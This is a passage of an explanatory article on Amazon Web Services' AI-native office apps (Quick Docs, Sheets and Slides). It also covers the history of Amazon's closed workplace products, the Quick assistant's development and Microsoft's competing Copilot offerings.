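# Amazon's Quick Docs, Quick Sheets and Quick Slides: AI rivals to Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint

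## What Amazon announced on 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing division of Amazon, announced three office applications: Quick Docs for documents, Quick Sheets for spreadsheets and Quick Slides for presentations. It announced them at re:Invent, its annual week-long conference in Las Vegas. All three are part of Quick, the AI assistant that AWS sells to companies for their employees. They compete with Microsoft 365, which contains Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and with Google Workspace, which contains Docs, Sheets and Slides.

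The applications' main selling point is that people and AI agents edit the same file. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks and act in other programs. The agent has its own cursor, so colleagues can see where it is working. It can leave and answer comments, and propose edits as tracked changes, which a person can accept or reject.

Amazon published its own post, *AWS Quick's new AI-native productivity tools transform how work gets done*, at 12:01 a.m. Las Vegas time. In it, AWS vice president Jigar Thakkar (2026) gives a quarterly marketing plan, a budget tracker and a pitch deck as typical pieces of office work, which correspond roughly to the three applications. He writes that the material for such work is scattered across emails, chats and databases. Quick can already reach many of those places through connectors, which let it read from other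 programs and sometimes act in them. So a sales lead could ask an agent to revise a paragraph on a slide using feedback that a customer emailed the week before, while a colleague in finance has another agent add prices that the two sides agreed in a chat to a spreadsheet. The post also covered a catalogue of specialised agents for seven industries, a plan to bring Quick to HP computers and a link to Kiro, Amazon's programming tool.

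AWS announced the suite on 30 November 2026, with previews to follow. A preview is a release that customers can try before a product is generally available. The preview of Quick Docs was due in December and those of Quick Sheets and Quick Slides in January 2027, according to CBS News' *Amazon introduces docs, sheets and slides tools*. But Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president for agentic AI, had told journalists at a briefing on 26 November that the company was "excited to launch" the suite, Ross Kelly (2026) reported in *AWS Quick* for the trade site IT Pro. In its notice for Quick Docs, dated 29 November and reproduced in Releasebot's *Amazon Quicksight Updates & Release Notes* (2026), AWS wrote that it "now offers Quick Docs in preview", but it also asked administrators to apply and promised access from December to those it accepted. AWS had begun that rollout by 4 December, Wade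 Tyler Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Expands Amazon Quick With AI-Native Apps, Industry Tools* for CRN, a magazine for technology resellers.

### AWS and the office suite

AWS rents out processing power, storage and databases that run in Amazon's data centres. Customers use them over the internet instead of buying and running their own machines. Quick's files can draw on AWS services such as Amazon S3, which stores files and other data, and Amazon Aurora, a database. Fortune (2026) put AWS's 2025 revenue at $128.7 billion, up 20% on the year before, and its operating income at $45.6 billion, which made it the most profitable part of Amazon.

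An office suite, a set of programs for everyday paperwork, is a different kind of product with different users. When Fortune (2017) discussed a rumour that AWS was working on one, it expected word processing, spreadsheets and presentation software, which are still the usual core. A word processor is for text that people will read as pages. A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, some holding figures and others holding formulas that calculate from them, so changing one cell can alter many more. Presentation software makes slides for meetings. Fortune also observed that Microsoft and Google, which both had large applications businesses, were building clouds to compete with AWS, so it made sense for AWS to move into applications. AWS therefore competes with both companies in office software as well as cloud computing.

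Buyers compare any new office program with Word, Excel and PowerPoint, which Millward calls "dominant". This is partly habit, since people have used them for decades, and partly because organizations exchange office files. A customer expects a supplier's spreadsheet quotation to open with its formulas intact, and a lawyer expects to see the changes the other side's lawyer marked in a Word contract. A firm that adopts another program still has to exchange files with those that haven't.

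Amazon's own products are good evidence of this position. Before AWS had its own editors, it made Quick able to produce files for Microsoft's. Thakkar says the more than 500 functions in Quick Sheets let teams keep using formulas they already know, which they would have learned elsewhere.

### One forecast, updated by a chatbot and by an agent

A sales forecast shows the difference between a chatbot and an agent fairly well. It is a spreadsheet in which a finance team estimates income from signed and expected deals. GeekRadar's *AWS Quick puts an agent inside the document* (2026) describes an example from AWS's demonstration, which used invented customer records. In the example, a customer agrees to a three-year renewal worth $384,000 a year, but a document that colleagues are still editing gives the term as one year.

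With a chatbot, a person has to move the information. An analyst learns of the new term, finds the call notes, copies the relevant lines and some of the forecast into a chat window, and asks what should change. The chatbot replies with text, perhaps including a corrected row, but however good its reasoning, it changes none of the files. The analyst then opens the spreadsheet and types the figures into the right cells. She also has to remember that a slide and a document mention the same deal.

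An agent can do much of this work itself. It reads the call notes or the entry in the company's customer relationship management (CRM) software, where sales staff record their deals. It then finds the forecast, works out which cells depend on the contract, and edits them or proposes an edit. The analyst reviews the changes. In the demonstration frames, Quick adds the contract term to a slide's headline, changes a cell in the forecast and attaches a comment to the outdated document. The comment cites the call notes and lets the author choose whether to accept the change.

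That review matters because the agent could make a plausible mistake with the figures. If the annual price has stayed at $384,000, next year's forecast should not change, but the customer's total commitment rises from $384,000 to $1,152,000. An agent that put the larger figure in a column of annual revenue would overstate the year by $768,000, and the cell would not look wrong. A chatbot could make the same error, but a person would then have to copy the figure into the sheet and might notice. GeekRadar argues that the source note and the tracked change are more useful to a reviewer than the visible cursor, because they present a particular claim to accept, correct or leave open. This seems right, since the cursor helps only someone who happens to be watching.

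Agents vary in how much they may do without asking. Reuters' *Amazon's AWS adds tools to Quick productivity software to rival Google, Microsoft* (2026) describes them as able to act with little or no human intervention. In an October notice, AWS said they act on a user's behalf, for example by sending email, updating records and creating tickets. The distinction between chatbots and agents is not sharp, since a chatbot with permission to open files and save changes is already close to being an agent, and Quick has features of both kinds.

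### Beside the program, inside it, or around it

Companies have tried three ways of combining an AI assistant with office software, and the same forecast could pass through any of them.

The assistant can run in a separate window beside the office program. It reads files and messages from other software and returns an answer or a finished file, which the user opens in Excel or Word. Quick worked this way when Amazon introduced it in October 2025. GeekWire noted then that Amazon, unlike its rivals, owned no office suite and would have to persuade people to use Quick on top of other companies' tools. A later version worked across Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, Zoom and Salesforce, and The Next Web saw it as aimed directly at Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document and visual creation in chat* (2026) describes a feature, added in April 2026, that let users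 ask for a briefing, a slide deck or a spreadsheet in the conversation. GeekRadar adds that the spreadsheet could contain formulas that recalculate when the inputs change. The arrangement is weaker after the first draft, because the assistant is not in the window where colleagues are editing the file.

Placing the assistant inside the office program removes that gap. The best-known example is Copilot, which Microsoft builds into Word, Excel, PowerPoint and its other workplace products so that users can ask for a change without leaving the file. Google has done much the same in Workspace. Quick has had a version of this since 17 August 2026, the date of AWS's *Amazon Quick Microsoft 365 extensions are now generally available* (2026). The extensions put Quick into Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook, where AWS says it can mark up documents with proposed changes, build financial models, prepare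 presentations and manage an inbox. This is the least disruptive choice for a company with years of Word and Excel files, but Microsoft owns the programs, so AWS can add only what Microsoft lets an outside extension do.

Microsoft and Google put AI agents into office programs that people have used for decades, while Quick Docs, Quick Sheets and Quick Slides put the office programs inside an AI workspace. *AWS introduces AI-native office suite and Kiro integration for Quick* (Dotson, 2026), an article on the technology site SiliconANGLE, treats this difference as the central point of the announcement. The user starts in Quick, where the assistant already has access to her email, chats and business data, and opens a document there. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, gave the commercial reason in his re:Invent keynote, saying that customers increasingly want to stay inside Quick instead of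 moving among several applications.

Owning the editor also lets AWS decide what the file records about each change and give the agent access to that record. Thakkar writes that Quick combines each file's change log with its knowledge graph, a stored record of the user's people, projects and files and how they are related, to avoid repeating recommendations. The drawback is that the file is now in a program that most of a company's customers and suppliers do not have.

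AWS therefore sells all three designs, and an employee may well use more than one in a day. Russell Jukes, the chief digital information officer of DXC Technology, a services company that uses Quick, told Millward that people use different AI tools depending on the product they are already working in. He said someone writing an email might use Copilot, while someone working in Quick would use Quick. Dotson expects the approaches to converge and competition to depend on where people start their working day. If he is right, the three new applications are partly a way to get people to start it in Quick.

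### What "AI-native" means

Amazon calls the new applications "AI-native", meaning that it designed them from the start for agents as well as people. Thakkar mentions an "agent-first architecture" and connections to live data, which keep figures linked to their source and update them when it changes. He contrasts this with older office programs to which companies added AI later, and argues that these "bolted-on" tools keep AI from ever being used to its full potential.

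The idea is reasonable, since a program written for one person at a keyboard may make it hard for an agent to find its way around a file or show where a figure came from. But the claim is about how AWS designed the software, which does not guarantee good results. The stronger claim, that AI added to Word and Excel always falls short, is hard to reconcile with AWS having spent part of the same year adding Quick to both programs and advertising it for "complex local tasks". A fair comparison would give Quick inside Excel and Quick Sheets the same forecast, with the same contract change, and count the wrong cells and the minutes a reviewer needs to find them. Customers cannot run that test before the January preview.

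### Amazon's account and the reporters'

Most of what was public about the applications on 30 November came from Amazon. Thakkar's post is the source for the details about the agent's cursor, comments and tracked changes, the 500 functions and the links to live data. It also lists 3M, Allianz and BMW Group among the companies that use Quick. These companies are customers of the existing assistant, so their use of Quick is not evidence about the new editors, which AWS had not yet released.

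The 26 November briefing contained more sales argument than new detail. Kelly quotes Sivasubramanian promising a "new kind of productivity suite" in which teams work alongside agents that draw directly on a company's business data. Dotson quotes him from a press conference as saying that most productivity tools "were built pre-AI era". Thakkar made nearly the same point to Reuters in an interview, saying earlier tools were "not designed for agents and humans working together". Although three outlets reported this argument, it comes from two executives at Amazon, which sells the product.

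Outside observers compared the products with rivals and interpreted Amazon's strategy. Dotson's account of the reversed design is his own analysis, as is GeekRadar's argument about what a reviewer needs. GeekRadar worked from AWS's demonstration images, which can show what the designers intend but not how often the agent picks the wrong cell. Amazon says more than 150,000 of its employees use the technology behind Quick Docs each month. This is the only large usage figure, and GeekRadar points out that it counts internal use of the underlying technology and that customers had yet to try the editor.

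## Amazon's earlier workplace software and why most of it closed

AWS's first product for colleagues who work on documents together was WorkDocs, which dates from 2014. AWS later added an email service, a meetings service and a tool for building apps from spreadsheets. By the end of 2026, it had closed three of these four products and set a closing date for the other.

| Product | Purpose | Announced | Closed to new customers | End of support |
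|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkDocs | Storing and reviewing files | 10 July 2014 | 26 April 2024 | 25 April 2025 |
| WorkMail | Email and calendars | 28 January 2015 | 30 April 2026 | 31 March 2027 |
| Chime | Meetings, calls and chat | 14 February 2017 | 19 February 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Honeycode | Apps built from spreadsheets | June 2020 | 2023 | 29 February 2024 |

AWS's own notices give the end dates: *Services in Full Shutdown* for WorkDocs, *Services in Sunset* for WorkMail, *Update on Support for Amazon Chime* for Chime, and a line added to the top of the launch post *Introducing Amazon Honeycode* for Honeycode. Tech Reformers' *Amazon WorkDocs Woes*, whose author found the notice, gives the date when WorkDocs stopped taking customers.

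### WorkDocs and WorkMail

AWS announced WorkDocs as Zocalo and renamed it in January 2015, when Jeff Barr introduced the company's email service in *Amazon WorkMail*. Barr, who wrote AWS's launch posts, had a use for Zocalo. He used to email drafts to reviewers around the company, often with five to ten under way, and found it tedious to reconcile their overlapping edits.

Zocalo kept each draft in one place. Reviewers highlighted a passage and left a comment, and the owner saw the comments grouped by version and page. Zocalo didn't handle writing, so the owner edited the draft in another program and uploaded a new version. If the draft was a Word file, the owner could download a copy with all the comments in it.

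AWS charged $5 per user per month for Zocalo, including 200 GB of storage, and pitched it to companies tired of "old guard" document systems (AWS, 2014). Its first rivals were the storage companies Box and Dropbox (HotHardware, *Amazon Zocalo Sets Its Gun Sights On Box And Dropbox*). Later, *Amazon Targets Microsoft's Office Megalith* (Darrow, 2017) compared it with Microsoft's OneDrive and Google Drive, which were harder rivals because Microsoft and Google also made the programs people used to write the files.

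WorkMail hosted a company's email and calendars, so the company did not need its own mail server. AWS offered it as a preview in January 2015 and released it to all customers a year later, according to InfoQ's *Amazon Releases Cloud-based Email and Calendaring Service* (2016). A 50 GB mailbox cost $4 per user per month, or $6 with WorkDocs. Customers could choose the region where AWS stored their mail, and AWS encrypted the stored mail.

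Darrow named Outlook and Gmail as WorkMail's competitors, but AWS (2015) advertised built-in support for Outlook so that employees could keep the mail program they knew. This made switching easier, but it also meant that many WorkMail customers would still depend on Microsoft for their mail program. AWS's *Amazon WorkMail end of support* recommends Kopano Cloud, Zoho Mail and Zoom Mail as replacements, all made by other companies.

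### Chime and the office suite of 2017

Chime grew out of Amazon's 2015 purchase of Biba, a San Francisco maker of meeting and chat software (GeekWire, 2025). AWS (2017) promised video and audio meetings that started with one click, along with chat and screen sharing. The market already had strong suppliers, including Microsoft and Cisco, which Darrow (2017) named in the headline *Amazon Is Challenging Microsoft and Cisco With a Yet Another Service*.

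Within months, Chime was the "communication tool of choice within the AWS team", Barr wrote in AWS's *Amazon Chime Update*, and it was Amazon's standard for internal meetings until 2025. Few people outside the company adopted it. GeekWire's reporters, who occasionally used it to meet Amazon staff, found it "basically adequate" but without many of the advanced features of other services. New users took longer to join meetings and set up their sound, and Amazon employees habitually apologised.

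AWS closed the program for office workers in stages. It gave some customers until 8 September 2026, and people with free accounts can still use the chat features. AWS also kept the Chime SDK, a kit that developers, who have always been its main customers, use to add calls and messaging to their own applications.

Ten days after Chime's launch, the technology news site The Information reported that AWS was considering an office suite. Constellation Research's *Amazon Reportedly Wants to Take the Fight to Office 365, G Suite* (2017) quotes the main passages. According to the report, AWS had told some large customers that it might bundle WorkMail, WorkDocs and Chime to compete with Microsoft's Office 365 and Google's G Suite. The Information's sources were a person briefed on the plans and a former AWS employee, who said the work was at an early stage and AWS had not decided which applications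 to include.

Darrow took this to mean a full "Microsoft Office killer", but The Information had been more cautious. GeekWire noted at the time that it was unclear whether the suite would even include a word processor, although one source thought an update to AppStream, another AWS service, might lead to one.

Constellation had called a full AWS suite "more a question of when than if", but it took more than nine years to arrive. In the meantime, AWS let WorkDocs users edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files together, as it announced on its business productivity blog. Before that, they had to edit the files in Microsoft's desktop programs and upload them again.

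Constellation also wondered whether AWS wanted to make money from the suite itself or use it to sell more cloud computing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that customers with both Office 365 and Azure, Microsoft's cloud, used eight times as much Azure capacity. That figure may overstate Office's effect on Azure use, since large companies already committed to Microsoft would probably buy a lot of both anyway.

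### Honeycode

Honeycode was the closest of the four to a spreadsheet. Users set up tables and formulas much as in Excel, then built a web or mobile app from them without writing code. In AWS's to-do example, one table listed each task with its owner, due date and whether it was done. A screen in the app showed only the unfinished tasks, sorted by date, and an automation sent a reminder for any task not marked as done.

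AWS never took Honeycode out of beta, the trial stage. A redesign in April 2022 made it simpler but removed some features. DevClass, a news site for programmers, judged that Honeycode's biggest problem was limited adoption, because its user forum had few new topics each month. The site contrasted it with Microsoft's Power Apps, a rival that was proving popular with business users. However, one customer replied to the closure notice that his company had built its "entire infrastructure" on Honeycode. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, who said he had been an engineer on Honeycode in 2017, thought it unsuitable for serious applications because it lacked testing tools and source control, which records every version of a program's code.

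### Why Connect did better

AWS's one clear success in business applications is Amazon Connect, software for the contact centres where companies answer customers' calls. Its revenue reached an annualised rate of $1 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Amazon tried selling office software and failed*. That was less than 1% of AWS's revenue for the year. In 2026 AWS renamed the product Amazon Customer Connect and used the Connect name for a family of products for supply chains, recruitment and health care.

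The Next Web attributes the difference to the kind of product. It describes WorkDocs, WorkMail and Chime as generic tools for office workers that competed "with Microsoft on Microsoft's terms", and the Connect family as specialised tools for work that Amazon already does on a large scale.

Another, simpler difference is probably that a company can change its contact-centre software without asking anyone else to change, because customers keep dialling the same number. Meetings and shared documents involve people outside the company, who have to use whatever program the host has chosen. Chime's confused guests are a small example of this problem. Honeycode, however, fits neither explanation well. It did not copy a Microsoft Office program, and a team could use it without involving outsiders, but it failed sooner than the rest.

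### Amazon becomes a Microsoft 365 customer

Amazon had long run versions of Office on its own servers. In October 2023 the news site Insider reported that Amazon had agreed to pay Microsoft $1 billion over five years for more than a million user licences for the cloud version, Microsoft 365. The report relied on an unnamed source and an internal memo, and neither company had confirmed it when AWSInsider's *Strange Bedfellows* (2023) covered the story. If the figures are right, Amazon agreed to pay at most about $17 per licence per month.

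The deal is no longer in doubt, since Amazon's chief information security officer, CJ Moses, discussed it openly in Bloomberg's *Amazon Paused Rollout of Microsoft Office for a Year After Hacks* (2024). Bloomberg still attributed the $1 billion figure to the earlier report. Amazon paused the rollout after Midnight Blizzard, a Russia-linked group, broke into Microsoft's corporate systems in late 2023 and read some employees' email. Moses advised Amazon's leaders to suspend the rollout in early 2024. He said Microsoft could not yet tell Amazon whether the hackers were out of its systems.

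Amazon then examined the software and gave Microsoft a list of changes it wanted. It asked for better checks that each user had permission to open an application. It also asked for an almost immediate log of what users did there, so that its automated systems could look for signs of an attack. Microsoft had assembled the suite from once-separate products that checked and tracked users in different ways, some of which fell short of Amazon's standards. Engineers from both companies spent months on the changes.

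The rollout was under way by February 2025, when Amazon also announced the end of Chime. Employees were getting Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, plus Teams for meetings and OneDrive and SharePoint for files. Amazon made Zoom its standard for internal meetings and kept Teams for cases that needed a close link to Microsoft's other programs. Thurrott's *Amazon Kills Chime, Adopts Zoom and Microsoft 365* described Zoom as an unnecessary expense for a company already paying for Teams. GeekWire found the choice sensible, since Zoom is an AWS customer and Microsoft is AWS's rival.

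Amazon's purchase of Microsoft 365 shows that it would not rely on AWS's products alone. It does not prove that those products were bad, because a company of Amazon's size regularly exchanges Office files with suppliers and customers. Amazon says 150,000 employees use the technology behind Quick Docs, but Chime's history is a reason for caution about that figure, since heavy use inside the company did not bring in customers then.

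### How good are the explanations?

Amazon has only partly explained these closures. In its notices for Chime and WorkMail, AWS mentioned little beyond "careful consideration". A spokesperson told GeekWire that Chime's use outside Amazon was limited and that partners offered good alternatives. That is credible, but it doesn't explain why use was low. AWS also closes products other than office software. Its list of discontinued services has more than 40 entries, most of them for developers and system administrators.

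The best-supported explanation is that the products did less than their rivals. In 2017 companies that worked with AWS told The Information that Amazon's services had sold less well because they were less advanced than Google's or Microsoft's. GeekWire and AppleInsider's *Amazon considering office suite to pilfer enterprise customers from Microsoft, Google* both repeated this, so the three reports count as one piece of evidence. Other details support it. WorkMail gained a way to keep all sent and received email, which banks and health companies needed to comply with regulations, only in November 2016, almost two years after its launch. GeekWire's reporters noticed features missing from Chime, and the former engineer listed those missing from Honeycode.

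AWS did not make up for the gaps with lower prices either. In 2017 it charged $6 per user per month for WorkMail and WorkDocs together. Office 365 started at the same price, and G Suite, which included Google Docs, started at $5. A customer who chose AWS would have paid at least as much as for either rival's cheapest plan and still needed a word processor.

The Next Web stresses the installed base, the existing customers to whom a company can easily sell more software. Microsoft 365 has 450 million business users, and AWS had nothing comparable in office software. This must have made selling harder, especially for email and storage, which Microsoft and Google included in their suites. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Zoom had no office suite of that size either, and Amazon itself chose Zoom over Teams, which it was already paying for.

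Poor integration with other software is a weaker explanation for the closures. DevClass suggests that Honeycode may have suffered from limited integration with other services, particularly early on. But WorkDocs and WorkMail connected to each other and to companies' directories of employee accounts, and WorkMail also worked with Outlook.

There is no direct evidence, such as budgets or staff numbers, that AWS invested too little in any of the four. Honeycode's three and a half years in beta and WorkMail's slow additions could reflect too little investment, but they could also reflect poor choices by a well-funded team. AWS did not give up quickly. It ran WorkDocs for almost eleven years and Chime for nine, and WorkMail will have lasted twelve when it closes in March 2027.

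## The Quick assistant from October 2025 to August 2026

AWS launched Quick on 9 October 2025 under the name Amazon Quick Suite. AWS had closed WorkDocs that April and announced the end of Chime, but Quick did not replace either. It worked alongside the programs a company already had, so customers could try it without giving those up.

Quick grew out of QuickSight, AWS's service for analysing business data and showing the results in charts and dashboards. QuickSight customers received Quick Suite as an upgrade. According to AWS's *Announcing Amazon Quick Suite*, the upgrade changed the interface and added AI features but kept customers' data, permissions and security settings the same. AWS also said Quick Suite would inherit QuickSight's compliance status, including its approvals for US health data and federal agencies. Quick had an advantage over Chime and WorkMail because it started with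 customers who had already connected company data to QuickSight and cleared the service with their security staff.

Quick also replaced Amazon Q Business, an AI assistant AWS had launched about 18 months earlier. GeekWire reported that Julia White, AWS's marketing chief, told Bloomberg the company would encourage Q Business customers to switch to Quick. Amazon Q had a mixed record. Tech Brew's *Amazon claims its new workplace AI software can curb app sprawl* described Quick as building on Q and noted that Business Insider had recently cited internal review documents about Q's accuracy problems.

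The product's name changed twice. By April 2026, AWS had dropped "Suite" and was using the name Amazon Quick in its notices. In November, it announced the office applications as part of AWS Quick.

### What the first version contained

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Chat agents | Answering questions and doing small tasks; a team could set up its own, such as a sales agent with access to prices |
| Quick Research | Longer reports with citations, drawn from company data and the internet |
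| Quick Sight | Dashboards, charts and "what if" analysis |
| Quick Flows | Simple, repeated tasks that any employee could set up by describing them |
| Quick Automate | Longer processes across departments, such as taking on a new customer, for technical teams to set up |
| Quick Index | A searchable store of files and application data, which the other parts used |
| Spaces | Collections of files and data for one team or project |

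Amazon tried Quick on its own staff first. It said it had rolled Quick out to tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of outside companies, including 3M and the manufacturer Jabil. Even at the top of that range, the number of employees would be less than a tenth of the number for whom Amazon had reportedly bought Microsoft 365. Amazon also said Quick had cut some complex data analysis from months to minutes. A saving that large probably comes from a few favourable tasks, and is a poor guide to how much time Quick saves in an ordinary week.

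GeekWire called Amazon's lack of an office suite a "big hurdle", but Jose Kunnackal John, the director of Quick Suite, presented it as a benefit when he showed the product to journalists in Manhattan. He told Tech Brew that companies had a "plethora of tools", each with its own AI, but that a worker's information was rarely all in one place. Quick was meant to bring it together. An assistant that works across many suppliers' software can draw on more of a company's information, but employees have to remember to open it.

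### How Quick answers a request

Amazon (2026) illustrated its April article on Quick with a request like that of a sales manager who asks the assistant to prepare her for a meeting with a customer.

Connectors give Quick access to email, shared files, databases and business programs such as Salesforce, which holds sales records, and Jira, which tracks tasks. At launch, Quick could connect to more than 1,000 outside applications through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI systems to other software, according to ETCentric's *AWS Quick Suite a One-Window AI Integration and Agent Tool* (2025). Quick Index processes uploaded files in advance so Quick can search them without rereading every page for each question.

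The manager should get answers only from material she has permission to see. *Use a chat agent*, in AWS's user guide, describes the source of those answers as the latest approved data that others have shared with the user. The same rule covers agents that colleagues build together. AWS explains that if one owner of an agent adds a file that another owner may not open, the second sees only "Resource unavailable". This protection depends on how well the company sets its own permissions. If someone has shared a salary file with the whole firm by mistake, an assistant that searches everything will make it easier to find.

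The knowledge graph supplies context that the manager did not type. The calendar entry for the meeting might link to the customer, the customer to a colleague who negotiated the contract, and that colleague to a recent set of slides. Quick can then look for the slides even though the manager did not mention them. AWS's FAQ describes the graph as private to each user, so two employees who ask the same question may get different answers. The FAQ does not explain how Quick decides that two items are related, which matters when a firm has two customers with similar names.

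A language model decides how to use all this. In Amazon's illustration, the task list includes searching the knowledge graph and reading files, which suggests that the model plans at least part of the work before it has the data. AWS describes planning in most detail for Quick Research, where Quick breaks a question into a research plan that the user can change in conversation. It then gathers evidence in the background for minutes or hours. The finished report cites its sources, so a reader can check what Quick used, but the citations don't show whether it missed a relevant email.

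AWS's FAQ does not name the models Quick uses. When AWS upgraded QuickSight, it said it had introduced no new model providers, but that does not identify the existing ones. AWS sells its cloud customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so there are several candidates. Without knowing which model Quick uses, a buyer cannot use its published test results to judge Quick, or tell whether a change in Quick's answers came from a change of model.

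Finally, Quick replies or acts. It might give the manager a briefing, draft an email to the customer or create a ticket for a colleague. It can also start a flow, a fixed series of steps that someone has set up in advance. For older systems that have no connector, Quick Automate includes an agent that moves through websites and fills in forms as a person would. The people who set up an automation can make it stop and wait for someone's approval, which is sensible for anything that leaves the company, since a mistake could reach a customer.

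### The desktop application and document creation

AWS made two additions to Quick at an event in San Francisco on 28 April 2026. One was an application for Windows and macOS, released as a preview. Until then, people had mostly used Quick in a web browser. The application could open files on the user's computer, send notifications and operate other desktop programs, according to AWS's *Amazon Quick now available as a desktop application for macOS and Windows* (2026).

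Quick also ran in the background. According to AWS's *Amazon Quick on your desktop*, it checked a user's calendar, email and messages for scheduling conflicts and missed follow-ups without being asked. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon revamps Quick as a proactive desktop app that gets work done* (2026) describes this as the main difference from other chatbots and reports that anyone could install the program, even without an AWS account. AWS had sold WorkDocs and WorkMail to companies, but an individual could now sign up for Quick without asking the IT department.

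AWS says the desktop program works with local files "without uploading them". This probably means that users don't have to upload files by hand. The files' contents may still leave the computer, and AWS hosts the knowledge graph on its own servers. AWS says it does not train models on customers' data in either the free or the paid plans.

The other addition let users create documents in the chat and download them as Word, PDF, PowerPoint or Excel files. In one example in the user guide, a user asks for a financial comparison of two options. AWS says Quick produces a workbook with a page of assumptions, yearly cash flows for each scenario and a page of charts. The formulas are live, so a colleague can test a different assumption without going back to Quick.

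There is little independent evidence of how well any of this worked. In Constellation Research's *AWS really wants you to try Amazon Quick, eyes enterprise adoption*, an analyst who had used Quick since its launch wrote that it was useful for daily and weekly workflows, and he liked that it remembered earlier sessions. He would use it if his company gave it to him, but he was undecided about paying for it on top of services from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. This is one person's opinion, but it is plausible that other people also like Quick without needing it.

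### The Microsoft 365 extensions

Two days after the San Francisco event, AWS released previews of Quick extensions for Excel and PowerPoint and updated its existing Word extension (AWS, *Amazon Quick adds Microsoft Excel, PowerPoint extensions and updates the Word extension*, 2026). On 17 August it made all three generally available, along with one for Outlook.

The Excel extension could import and clean data, draw charts and build pivot tables, which group and total the rows of a larger table. In PowerPoint, Quick made and revised slides from a company's data, using the company's templates. In Outlook, it sorted the inbox, scheduled meetings and drafted replies.

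The Word extension came closest to what AWS later promised for Quick Docs. It could draft a document with headings and tables or review an existing one. A user could ask for a review against any criteria, and the suggestions appeared in Word's own review tools, according to AWS's *Amazon Quick Microsoft Word extension*. Quick could also make extensive edits with track changes on and take part in the comments. A lawyer could therefore have Quick mark up a contract, then send the file to the other side, who would see ordinary Word changes without needing Quick.

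According to its Microsoft Marketplace page, the extension is available only to customers on Quick's Professional and Enterprise plans. It can read and change the open document and send data over the internet, and AWS keeps each conversation for 30 days. The page also advises users to check responses for accuracy.

On 17 June, between the two sets of releases, AWS added agents that keep working without a new request each time. AWS's *See how Quick works for your team* describes agents that work "continuously, over days and weeks". AI Radar's *Amazon Quick announces autonomous agents, multi-dataset analytics, and redesigned activity feed* (2026), a summary of AWS's notice, lists stalled deals, compliance alerts and purchase orders among the things they handle. An agent might, for example, check the sales records daily and alert a manager when a deal has not moved for a month.

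### "A franchise to protect"

In April AWS executives also explained why they thought the company could succeed in office software now, despite its poor record. White told reporters that AWS had no big legacy of SaaS (software as a service, which customers rent over the internet) and no "franchise to protect", according to The Next Web. She said this would let AWS build around agents more easily than others could. White had spent much of her career at Microsoft, which has the largest franchise in office software.

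Her argument is that a company that earns money from each user of an office program has a reason to avoid products that would let customers manage with fewer users or open the program less often. AWS had no such income to lose. But the incentive had not stopped Microsoft and Google, which were already adding agents to their office programs. Having no office business also meant that AWS had no office users, the weakness GeekWire had pointed out six months earlier.

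Garman, AWS's chief executive, thought that personal productivity software had not really changed in 30 years and that, with agents, "everything is going to be remade" (Oreskovic, 2026, *AWS CEO Matt Garman sees huge business opportunity for Amazon*). He expected other companies to build nearly all of the new applications and AWS to build "a handful". He also saw a financial reason to build them, because many could earn higher margins than AWS's infrastructure if AWS ran them on its own efficient data centres and charged for the extra value.

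The Next Web went further, writing in its headline that Amazon was betting on office software being "obsolete". It argued that an agent does not need a large base of existing users if it "replaces the application rather than sitting inside it". A supply-chain planner, for example, might ask one agent for a forecast instead of using several specialised programs. But the article was mostly about the Connect products, and it said Amazon was betting on replacement only in fields where the company had unusual expertise, such as logistics and hiring. Those fields do not include writing documents or making slides.

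Seven months later, Amazon announced a word processor, a spreadsheet program and a presentation program. This is hard to reconcile with the headline, but neither Garman nor White had claimed that people would stop using office programs, and "remade" can mean a new kind of spreadsheet as easily as no spreadsheet at all. In the same week as the April event, AWS had also enabled Quick to produce Word and Excel files and to work inside Excel and PowerPoint. Its customers evidently still wanted files that they could open, check and send to someone else.

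### Exporting and importing

Amazon says it built its own editors because people were exporting Quick's output to Word or Excel, sharing it with colleagues and then importing the changes back into Quick.

The way Quick creates documents made this likely. An AWS article on the feature, which the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE reposted as *Transforming professional work*, describes five steps. The user describes the document, watches Quick generate it, previews it beside the conversation, refines it and downloads it. To refine it, the user can ask for a broad change in the chat or comment on a passage, which Quick then rewrites. The refining happens before the download, and colleagues usually see the file only afterwards.

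Suppose she sends the financial comparison to two colleagues. One corrects an interest rate on the assumptions page, and the other fixes a formula in his own copy. The version in Quick has neither correction. If she asks Quick for another chart without first combining the two copies and uploading the result, the new workbook will have the same mistakes. Barr had a similar problem with emailed drafts in 2014, before Zocalo. A fast assistant makes it worse because it can produce a new version before anyone has finished correcting the last one.

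The extensions already let users avoid some of this. With Quick inside Word or Excel, the manager could ask for the next change in the file her colleagues had corrected, without exporting or importing anything. The problem is a good reason to put the assistant and the shared file in the same program, but that program does not have to be Amazon's.

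## What Microsoft, Google and the AI companies offered by late 2026

Microsoft already had a program for creating and editing documents with AI when AWS announced its own. On 17 November 2026, at its Ignite conference in San Francisco, Microsoft made Office in Copilot generally available. It puts full Word, Excel and PowerPoint editing inside the Copilot app, so users can ask for a document and finish it there. According to Microsoft (2026), the documents are real Office files, and every change also appears in the regular programs.

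This weakens the contrast Dotson drew two weeks later between Microsoft adding agents to its office programs and AWS bringing office programs into an AI workspace. By then Microsoft was doing both. In the earlier sales forecast example, an analyst could ask Copilot about the customer's three-year renewal, then open and correct the workbook in the same app. A colleague using ordinary Excel would see the correction without either of them exporting anything. AWS can match this only if everyone who edits the file uses Quick.

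The two companies' sales arguments had also become similar. Garman said customers wanted to stay inside Quick, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella called Copilot "the new operating system for work", according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*.

### What Copilot does

Copilot drafts and rewrites text in Word, analyses figures and writes formulas in Excel, and makes and revises slides in PowerPoint. In November Microsoft improved the brand kits in PowerPoint, which keep slides in a company's style, and added skills for sales teams. A new plugin for human resources staff lets Copilot draft Word documents from approved templates.

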